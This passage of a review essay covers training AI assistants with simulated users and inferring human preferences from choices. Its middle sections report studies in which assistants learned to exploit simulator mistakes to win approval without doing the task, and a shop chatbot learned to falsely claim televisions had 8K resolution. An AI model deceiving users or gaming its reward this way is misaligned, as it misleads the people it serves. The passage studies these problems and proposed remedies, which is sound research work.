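The tenfold saving still reflects a fair comparison, since all the methods used the same rater. It could be smaller with people, because they may find it hard to compare the answers on which the reward estimates disagree, and because inattentive ratings carry little information however carefully one selects the questions.

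### Users who are too easy to please

Another problem is that simulated users in a conversation also determine how hard the assistant's job is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured this on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent helps customers of an airline and a shop. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks.

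The simulated customers gave too much information at once and seldom got annoyed. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Simulators also rated the service too highly. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

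Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82% to 84% of the time with three leading models as customers. They compare this with 63.6% with people as customers, the same figure Zhou and colleagues obtained with the older agent. Part of this wider gap may therefore come from a better agent.

An assistant trained with simulated users can learn to exploit their mistakes. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators that accept wrong answers or give away the correct answer too early. A real user would reject a bad edit to a document, but a simulated one may accept it and compliment the assistant. The assistant then learns to get approval or extract the answer instead of doing the task.

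Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how far an assistant's performance with real users can differ from its performance in simulation:

gap ≤ R × [*H*δ₀ + (*H* − 1)δ₁ + … + 1 × δ_(H−1)]

Here, R is the largest possible reward per turn, H is the number of turns, and each δ measures how much the simulator's responses differ from a real user's at that turn. An error in the first turn counts H times because it affects every later turn. If δ is the same at every turn, the limit is 28Rδ for seven turns and 105Rδ for fourteen, so doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the limit.

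This explains why small errors can grow in a long conversation, but not how much they will. δ can range from 0 to 2, and when it is 0.5, the limit for a seven-turn conversation already equals the largest possible gap. Two users who want the same thing but phrase it differently could easily differ by that much.

The researchers then trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to edit documents and tutor students in mathematics. They compared an ordinary simulator with a *calibrated* one, which they had trained further to imitate recorded users. Editing scores measure overlap with a reference document (BLEU), and mathematics scores are the share of correct final answers.

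| Training | Editing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Stored conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the uncalibrated simulator made the assistant worse at editing than it had been before training, but training with the calibrated simulator improved it. In mathematics, the 2.2-point difference between the two simulators is within run-to-run variation.

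A larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the recorded users' messages, although the paper presents calibration as a way to ground the simulator in human behavior. The same model played the user in the final test, so the experiment shows that an assistant does better when its training users resemble its test users. Whether the assistant would also do better with people depends on how closely Qwen3-235B resembles them.

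### Ratings given after the outcome

Even a perfectly realistic simulator can train an assistant to mislead people if the person it simulates rates the assistant before seeing how its advice turns out. For example, a customer who is wrongly told that a cheap television has everything she wants will be pleased until she gets it home and finds that it doesn't. If she rates the assistant before then, her rating rewards the false claim.

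In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Llama-3.1-70B played a customer who needed a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking a shop's chatbot. The customer decided what to buy, if anything, and compared the service with another shop's. It made this comparison immediately in one condition, and in the other only after finding out whether the product had the feature. The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 such comparisons per model.

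When the chatbot trained on immediate feedback from simulated customers, their satisfaction rose but their purchases got worse. It learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. When it trained on feedback given in hindsight, satisfaction and purchase quality both rose.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. Ratings ranged from 1 to 5. A purchase scored 1 if the item had the required feature and −1 if it didn't, and buying nothing scored 0.

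| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (from returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

Both chatbots had learned only from simulated customers. People who talked to the deceptive one were at first as satisfied as those who talked to the other, so the simulator had reproduced a real human weakness, which the chatbot had learned to exploit. One way to correct the ratings would be to model that weakness. Liang and colleagues instead tell the rater the outcome before asking for a rating, so they don't need such a model.

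Simulated outcomes may often be wrong. The paper argues that the assistant still can't gain by making false promises, as long as the simulation of the outcome ignores what the assistant said. That removes the reason to deceive, but a wrong forecast can still teach the assistant to give bad advice. In the shop example, the product list settled whether a television had 8K resolution, but nothing similar exists for career advice.

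The participants' goals were also artificial, because the researchers told them which feature they needed. They could ask only a few set questions, and saw replies generated in advance. The study shows that hindsight feedback worked better than immediate feedback, but not how much the training helped people overall, because nobody tried the chatbot as it was before training.

### When does the training help real people?

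In a few settings, simulated feedback has produced assistants that people prefer. Feedback from one consistent GPT-4 rater was enough to achieve this for single answers to simple requests. For longer conversations, it seems to matter whether the simulated user has learned from real users' messages.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was Qwen2.5-14B instructed to play a person, and another was the same model after further training on what real people had written to chatbots. Other language models rated the conversations. Afterwards, 283 people worked on blog posts, stories and personal statements, comparing replies from two assistants for at least five turns.

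The assistant trained with the role-playing user improved its score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred it to the original only 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user to the original 58% of the time.

Simulating the user with a larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant, but using a larger model trained on real messages did. Personas such as "Be Impatient" helped somewhat: on a benchmark made from real conversations, the assistant trained with them beat the original assistant 61% of the time, compared with 68% for the assistant trained with the realistic user based on real messages. The benefit of realism was greatest in creative writing and insignificant in mathematics and coding, where the right answer depends less on the user.

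Testing an assistant with unfamiliar simulators can expose some failures before people see them. With the realistic user, the assistant from role-play training scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. Phan and colleagues tested MIMESIS this way. Under all nine unfamiliar simulators, agents trained with their simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5. But all nine were language models, which may share weaknesses that people don't have.

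The strongest positive result comes from personalization. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) generated more than a million preferences from simulated people and used them to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to adapt to a user after seeing a few of their choices. At test time the choices came from real people, so the model had to interpret human feedback using what it had learned from simulated feedback.

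Singh and colleagues found that the simulated people had to be varied and consistent. If they all wanted similar things, the model could ignore their choices. If one chose a vegan recipe and then a steakhouse for no reason, the choices would reveal little about her. When a persona did not determine a choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a detail to the persona to make later choices agree with it. This step made repeated choices by the same persona more predictable, from about the equivalent of a 66–34 split to about that of a 97–3 split.

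Fifty people then compared answers to 11 questions. They preferred the personalized answer 68% of the time over the original model's, and 72% of the time over one from a model trained on the same data without preference learning. Simulated users had preferred the personalized answer to the original model's 83% of the time, so much of the advantage carried over to real people. The questions covered harmless topics such as travel, and the researchers deliberately left out political and moral values.

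It is less clear how much of the 68% came from personalization. With simulated users, a version that apparently did not see the user's earlier choices still beat the original model 72% of the time, so the training may have improved the answers for everyone. Showing each participant some answers personalized to someone else would separate the effect of personalization from this general improvement.

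## Which simulator errors would distort the inferred preferences?

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) tested language models on nearly the same task that an observation model performs. It used nearly 10,000 problems from a large dataset of human gambles, such as a choice between a certain $5 and an even chance of $10. The prompt said that the person wanted as many dollars as possible and asked which gamble they would choose.

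When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it predicted the gamble with the higher expected value about 97% of the time. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this expected-value rule, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. Without reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier and matched neither the rule nor people's choices closely. GPT-4o came closer to the human choices when asked to predict what monkeys would do.

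The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because an appendix gives 0.54 for what seems to be the same comparison with GPT-4o and doesn't explain the difference. But GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus also scored well above people, at 0.76 to 0.93. The prompt may have contributed to these high scores by stating the goal so plainly. That hardly makes the result less relevant to reward learning, since inversion also involves stating a goal.

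The second half of the study tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. In an earlier experiment, people had ranked 47 choices between bundles of candy by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular candy. Taking that candy instead of two others, for example, suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else was on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.97, or at 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the candy.

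The 0.97 measures agreement with other observers, so it doesn't show that the models can read preferences from behavior accurately. Nobody checked either ranking against how much the choosers liked the candy. People's rankings also had a correlation of 0.98 with a model that treats the chooser as nearly rational. So people seem to read each other as more rational than they are, and the language models do the same.

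### Newer models

Later studies suggest that reasoning still makes models rely more on calculation. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning makes models' choices more value-maximizing, with weak loss aversion and little distortion of probabilities. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that DeepSeek and one of the GPT models followed expected value almost mechanically in a gambling task, while people's choices varied more. But all the models in that task distorted probabilities more than people did, and some sought risk much more, so not every error comes from being too rational.

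*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that people chose fairly consistently between possible gains but almost at random between possible losses, while Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash did the reverse. An assistant that used either model as its observation model would draw its firmest conclusions from people's choices between losses, which reveal the least about what they want.

The most recent test is also the closest to everyday preferences. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of products. Some prompts framed the purchase as a treat and others as practical, such as a routine replacement. Every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase was framed as a treat, as people tend to.

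According to the theory of human choice that the study tested, a treat should also make buyers less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and framing showed both changes, and larger models and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. No people answered these particular questions, so the comparison is with the theory and earlier human findings. Still, an assistant needs those sensitivities to work out how much a person would pay for something better, and a simulator can get them wrong even when its choices move in the right direction.

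### From wrong probabilities to wrong preferences

The table uses Bayes' rule to show the effects of four simulator errors, comparing people who have a certain want with people who don't. All the numbers are invented, and the probability of the want starts at 50% in each case.

| Error in the simulator | Behavior, and the want it may reveal | Real people with / without the want | Simulated people with / without | Correct conclusion | Conclusion using the simulator |
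|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too rational | Picks a more expensive green tariff; wants green power | 90% / 30% | 90% / 3% | 75% | 97% |
| Too little spread | Rates a bus plan at least 75 out of 100; wants better buses | 30% / 11% | 14% / 0.6% | 73% | 96% |
| Knows only averages | Takes the fast train; cares most about time | 80% / 40% | 60% / 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Ties actions too closely to attitudes | Drives to work; opposes the bus charge | 70% / 60% | 90% / 30% | 54% | 75% |

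In the first row, many people who only want cheap electricity pick the wrong tariff because the price lists are confusing. If simulated people make that mistake only 3% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o predicted the worse gamble, the assistant has almost no explanation for the choice except a preference for green power, so it infers that preference from what was often a mistake.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove a general version of this for the Boltzmann model and its reliability setting, b. Suppose someone mistakenly picks an option worth 1 less to them than the alternative. If the learner assumes b = 1, the person's true reward gives that choice a probability of 27%. If it assumes b = 5, the probability is 0.7%, so the learner nearly rules out the true reward. Setting b too low is safer. It makes the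 learner less confident, but if the person makes no mistakes, the true reward still fits their choices as well as any other.

Too little spread causes overconfidence even when the averages are right. The second row assumes that ratings follow a normal distribution around 60 for people who want better buses and 40 for people who don't. The standard deviation within each group is 28 for real people and 14 for simulated ones. For one particular rating, the evidence is:

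log of the likelihood ratio = (gap between the averages) × (rating − midpoint) / variance

Halving the standard deviation divides the variance by four, so the same rating counts for four times as much. If the simulator also halves the gap between the groups, the rating still counts for twice as much.

The worst error is to assign almost no probability to an answer for the people who actually give it, since one such answer can outweigh everything learned before. Hong and colleagues' guarantee uses a measure of model error that reflects this, because it is small only if the model allows for everything people really do. With some human data, a developer can estimate how overconfident the simulator is and shrink its log-likelihood ratios to match, but this won't help if the ratios favor the wrong preferences.

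A simulator that reproduces only averages gives the same probability under both wants, so the assistant stays at 50%. This is probably the least harmful of the four errors, because the assistant can recognize that it is still uncertain and ask. Digital twins are a little worse. Their answers differed from person to person, but mostly not in the way the real people's answers did, so an assistant might update on differences that don't exist.

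In the last row, most people drive because they own a car, whatever they think of the bus charge. GPT-4o-mini makes this kind of error when it exaggerates the link between climate beliefs and tree planting. The error grows as the assistant sees more trips. If it sees five such trips and treats them as independent, its estimate reaches 68% with the correct probabilities and 99.6% with the simulated ones. Even 68% is too high, because all five trips have the same explanation.

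### A correction that is too small

A simulator can also identify a bias but underestimate it. In the example of the confident and hesitant answers, the raters' choices imply a difference of 0.85 in favor of the confident one, including 1.2 from tone. Removing the effect of tone gives 0.85 − 1.2 = −0.35, so the hesitant answer should rank first. If a simulator estimates that effect at only 0.5, the corrected difference is 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35, and the confident answer still ranks first. Any estimate below 0.85 leaves this pair in the wrong order.

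Over many pairs, the partial correction helps. A worse but confident answer wrongly ranks first when it is worse by less than 1.2 without the correction, or by less than 0.7 with it. If these gaps are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the correction reduces the share of such answers ranked in the wrong order from 60% to 35%.

Training an assistant on the corrected rewards could undo much of that benefit. The assistant can still earn the remaining 0.7 on any question by sounding sure of itself, so it may learn to do so nearly as thoroughly as it would for a bonus of 1.2. If the simulator instead overestimated the effect at 1.9, the assistant would gain 0.7 by hedging every answer.

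### Answers that nobody has judged

Researchers can check a simulator only against choices that people have made, but training moves an assistant towards answers unlike any that people have seen. A simulator might accurately predict how tenants rate a one-page summary of a lease but fail on a 400-page contract, because a model processes every page and most tenants would stop reading after ten.

The guarantee from Hong and colleagues limits the error in the inferred reward, but not the damage from acting on that reward. They point out that no one can guarantee a limit on the damage without knowing where the assistant will use the reward, because some environments amplify small errors.

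Calibrating b on a familiar task may not help either. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted people, the best-fitting b was about the same whatever those people wanted. It varied much more for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about their chances, so a value measured on one task could be wrong for the next.

### Blind spots in common

Suppose an assistant drafts a lease that lets the landlord raise the rent at any time, and the tenant rejects it. If the assistant and the simulator come from the same base model, both may miss what is wrong with the clause. The simulator then assigns a higher probability to the tenant rejecting the lease for its stiff wording than for the rent clause. The assistant concludes that the tenant wants a friendlier tone, so it softens the wording and keeps the clause.

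Adding more models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If 12 models each have a typical error of 1, and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the average of all 12 still has a typical error of 0.8. When Sun and colleagues pooled their models, the results showed the predicted change in sensitivity to price and quality for only one of the five kinds of framing. This suggests that pooling models can't replace a check against people. It isn't evidence that related models fail together, because the models erred in quite varied ways.

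The check should use recorded choices rather than opinions about whether the simulator is realistic. Liu and colleagues note that people expect others to act rationally, so a simulator that is too rational can look human to the people reviewing it.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

Even a simulator that predicted every rating perfectly would not show which ratings were mistakes. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gave reward models extra information about each answer, including its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the question. The models' scores for telling preferred answers from rejected ones rose from under 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This improvement doesn't show which of these qualities people want.

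Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the answer depends on why developers are asking people to rate answers at all, and distinguishes three roles:

- *Extension*: raters apply the developers' own standards to cases that the developers have no time to judge.
- *Evidence*: raters provide information about facts, or about what the community thinks.
- *Authority*: raters are a representative group with some right to decide how the system behaves.

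Under extension, a rating is a mistake if the developers would disagree with it. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If raters provide evidence about facts, a preference for the confident answer is a mistake whenever that answer is less accurate. But if they provide evidence about the community's tastes, or have authority, the same preference may be what the developers need to know, and subtracting 1.2 would override it.

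A simulator trained on human ratings also learns the standard the raters applied, which may be inconsistent. Coyne observes that raters are often told to judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, but not whose view of harm to apply. Some will guess at company policy and others will use their own judgment. A simulator trained on their ratings would learn an unintended mixture of these standards.

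The roles also need different simulators. Simulated raters who agree too much might not be a problem for extension, where disagreement is mostly noise, but they are a problem for evidence about a community, where disagreement is part of what developers want to measure. Authority is the hardest role to simulate because it depends on who the raters are, so a forecast of how people would vote can't replace their vote. The nearest substitute in Coyne's discussion is a variant of constitutional AI in which a representative group of people chooses the principles and a model only applies them.

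### Is the Boltzmann model any better?

Defenders of simulators can reasonably reply that an assistant has to use some observation model, and a simulator only needs to be less wrong than the Boltzmann model.

The simulations in *Human irrationality* suggest that a rough model of human behavior is sometimes enough to improve the inferred preferences. When simulated people had systematic biases, treating them as Boltzmann choosers could be worse than ignoring their behavior and keeping the original guess. Knowing the type of bias was enough to do better, even when its assumed strength was wrong. A language model that has learned from its training text roughly how people procrastinate or stick with defaults might therefore be accurate enough.

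A known bias can make preferences easier to infer, as one driving example shows. A far-sighted driver changes lanes in the same way whether or not she likes speed, but a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if she likes it. The short-sighted driver's behavior therefore reveals her preference.

However, a Boltzmann model with b fixed at 1 is a weak baseline. Ghosal and colleagues estimate b by asking people to pursue a known reward and measuring how well they do. This improved inference for simulated people who were short-sighted or cared only about the most intense moments, but not for optimists. In a study with seven real people, the fitted b did better than the default when people demonstrated a route with awkward controls, and no worse when they only compared two routes. A developer can also measure a known bias, such as the effect of tone, and add it to the formula.

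A simulator that reasons as GPT-4o did about the gambles would probably do worse than a model fitted like this. It resembles a Boltzmann model with b set far too high, which is more harmful than setting b too low. A simulator seems more likely to do better where nobody has a formula to fit, as with politeness, haggling or sarcasm.

### A test with known payoffs

Comparing the two directly requires knowing what people really want. Asking them isn't enough because the same biases may affect their answers, as *Human irrationality* points out. An experimenter can get around this by deciding what people want, or at least what they earn.

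An experiment could assign each participant a random pay schedule, such as $2 for every minute saved on a journey and $1 for every change of train avoided, and then have them make choices of a kind that people often get wrong. A simulator and a fitted Boltzmann model would each infer the schedule from the choices alone. Researchers would then use each inferred schedule to plan new journeys for the participant, and the better inference would be the one that earned the participant more money. The journeys need to be new because a wrong schedule can fit the old choices well.

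*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) reports a similar test with two handwritten observation models. Participants learned a game in which a delivery van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs and bonuses along the way. They then compared pairs of short clips of the van. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

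Both observation models use the Boltzmann formula but differ in what they assume people are judging. The usual model adds up the money gained or lost within the clip, while the regret model measures how far the driving falls short of the best possible. If a clip ends just before a speeding car hits a wall, the usual model counts no loss, while the regret model counts the coming crash.

Two models can predict people's choices almost equally well, yet lead a learner to infer very different payoffs. The regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the usual model and 50% for guessing. But with samples of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model more often recovered payoffs good enough for near-optimal driving. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to improve the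 usual model's results, and without them it produced worse driving than random moves.

Other work gives people known rewards and has them use language. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), a user with fixed preferences over eight features of a flight describes the flight they want, and an assistant has to infer those preferences. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) uses 20 of these preference sets, and uses a language model only to turn the descriptions into lists of features. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to make people choose as the learner assumes, for example by showing them each clip's regret.

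The preferences from the delivery game are public, so researchers could fairly easily add a language model to that comparison. They would describe two clips in words, state a possible set of payoffs and ask the model which clip a player would prefer. If the model predicted the preferences best, that would show it can account for lapses of attention and planning, but not that it can distinguish a mistake from something the player wants, because in this game the experimenter has already defined any choice that earns less as a mistake.
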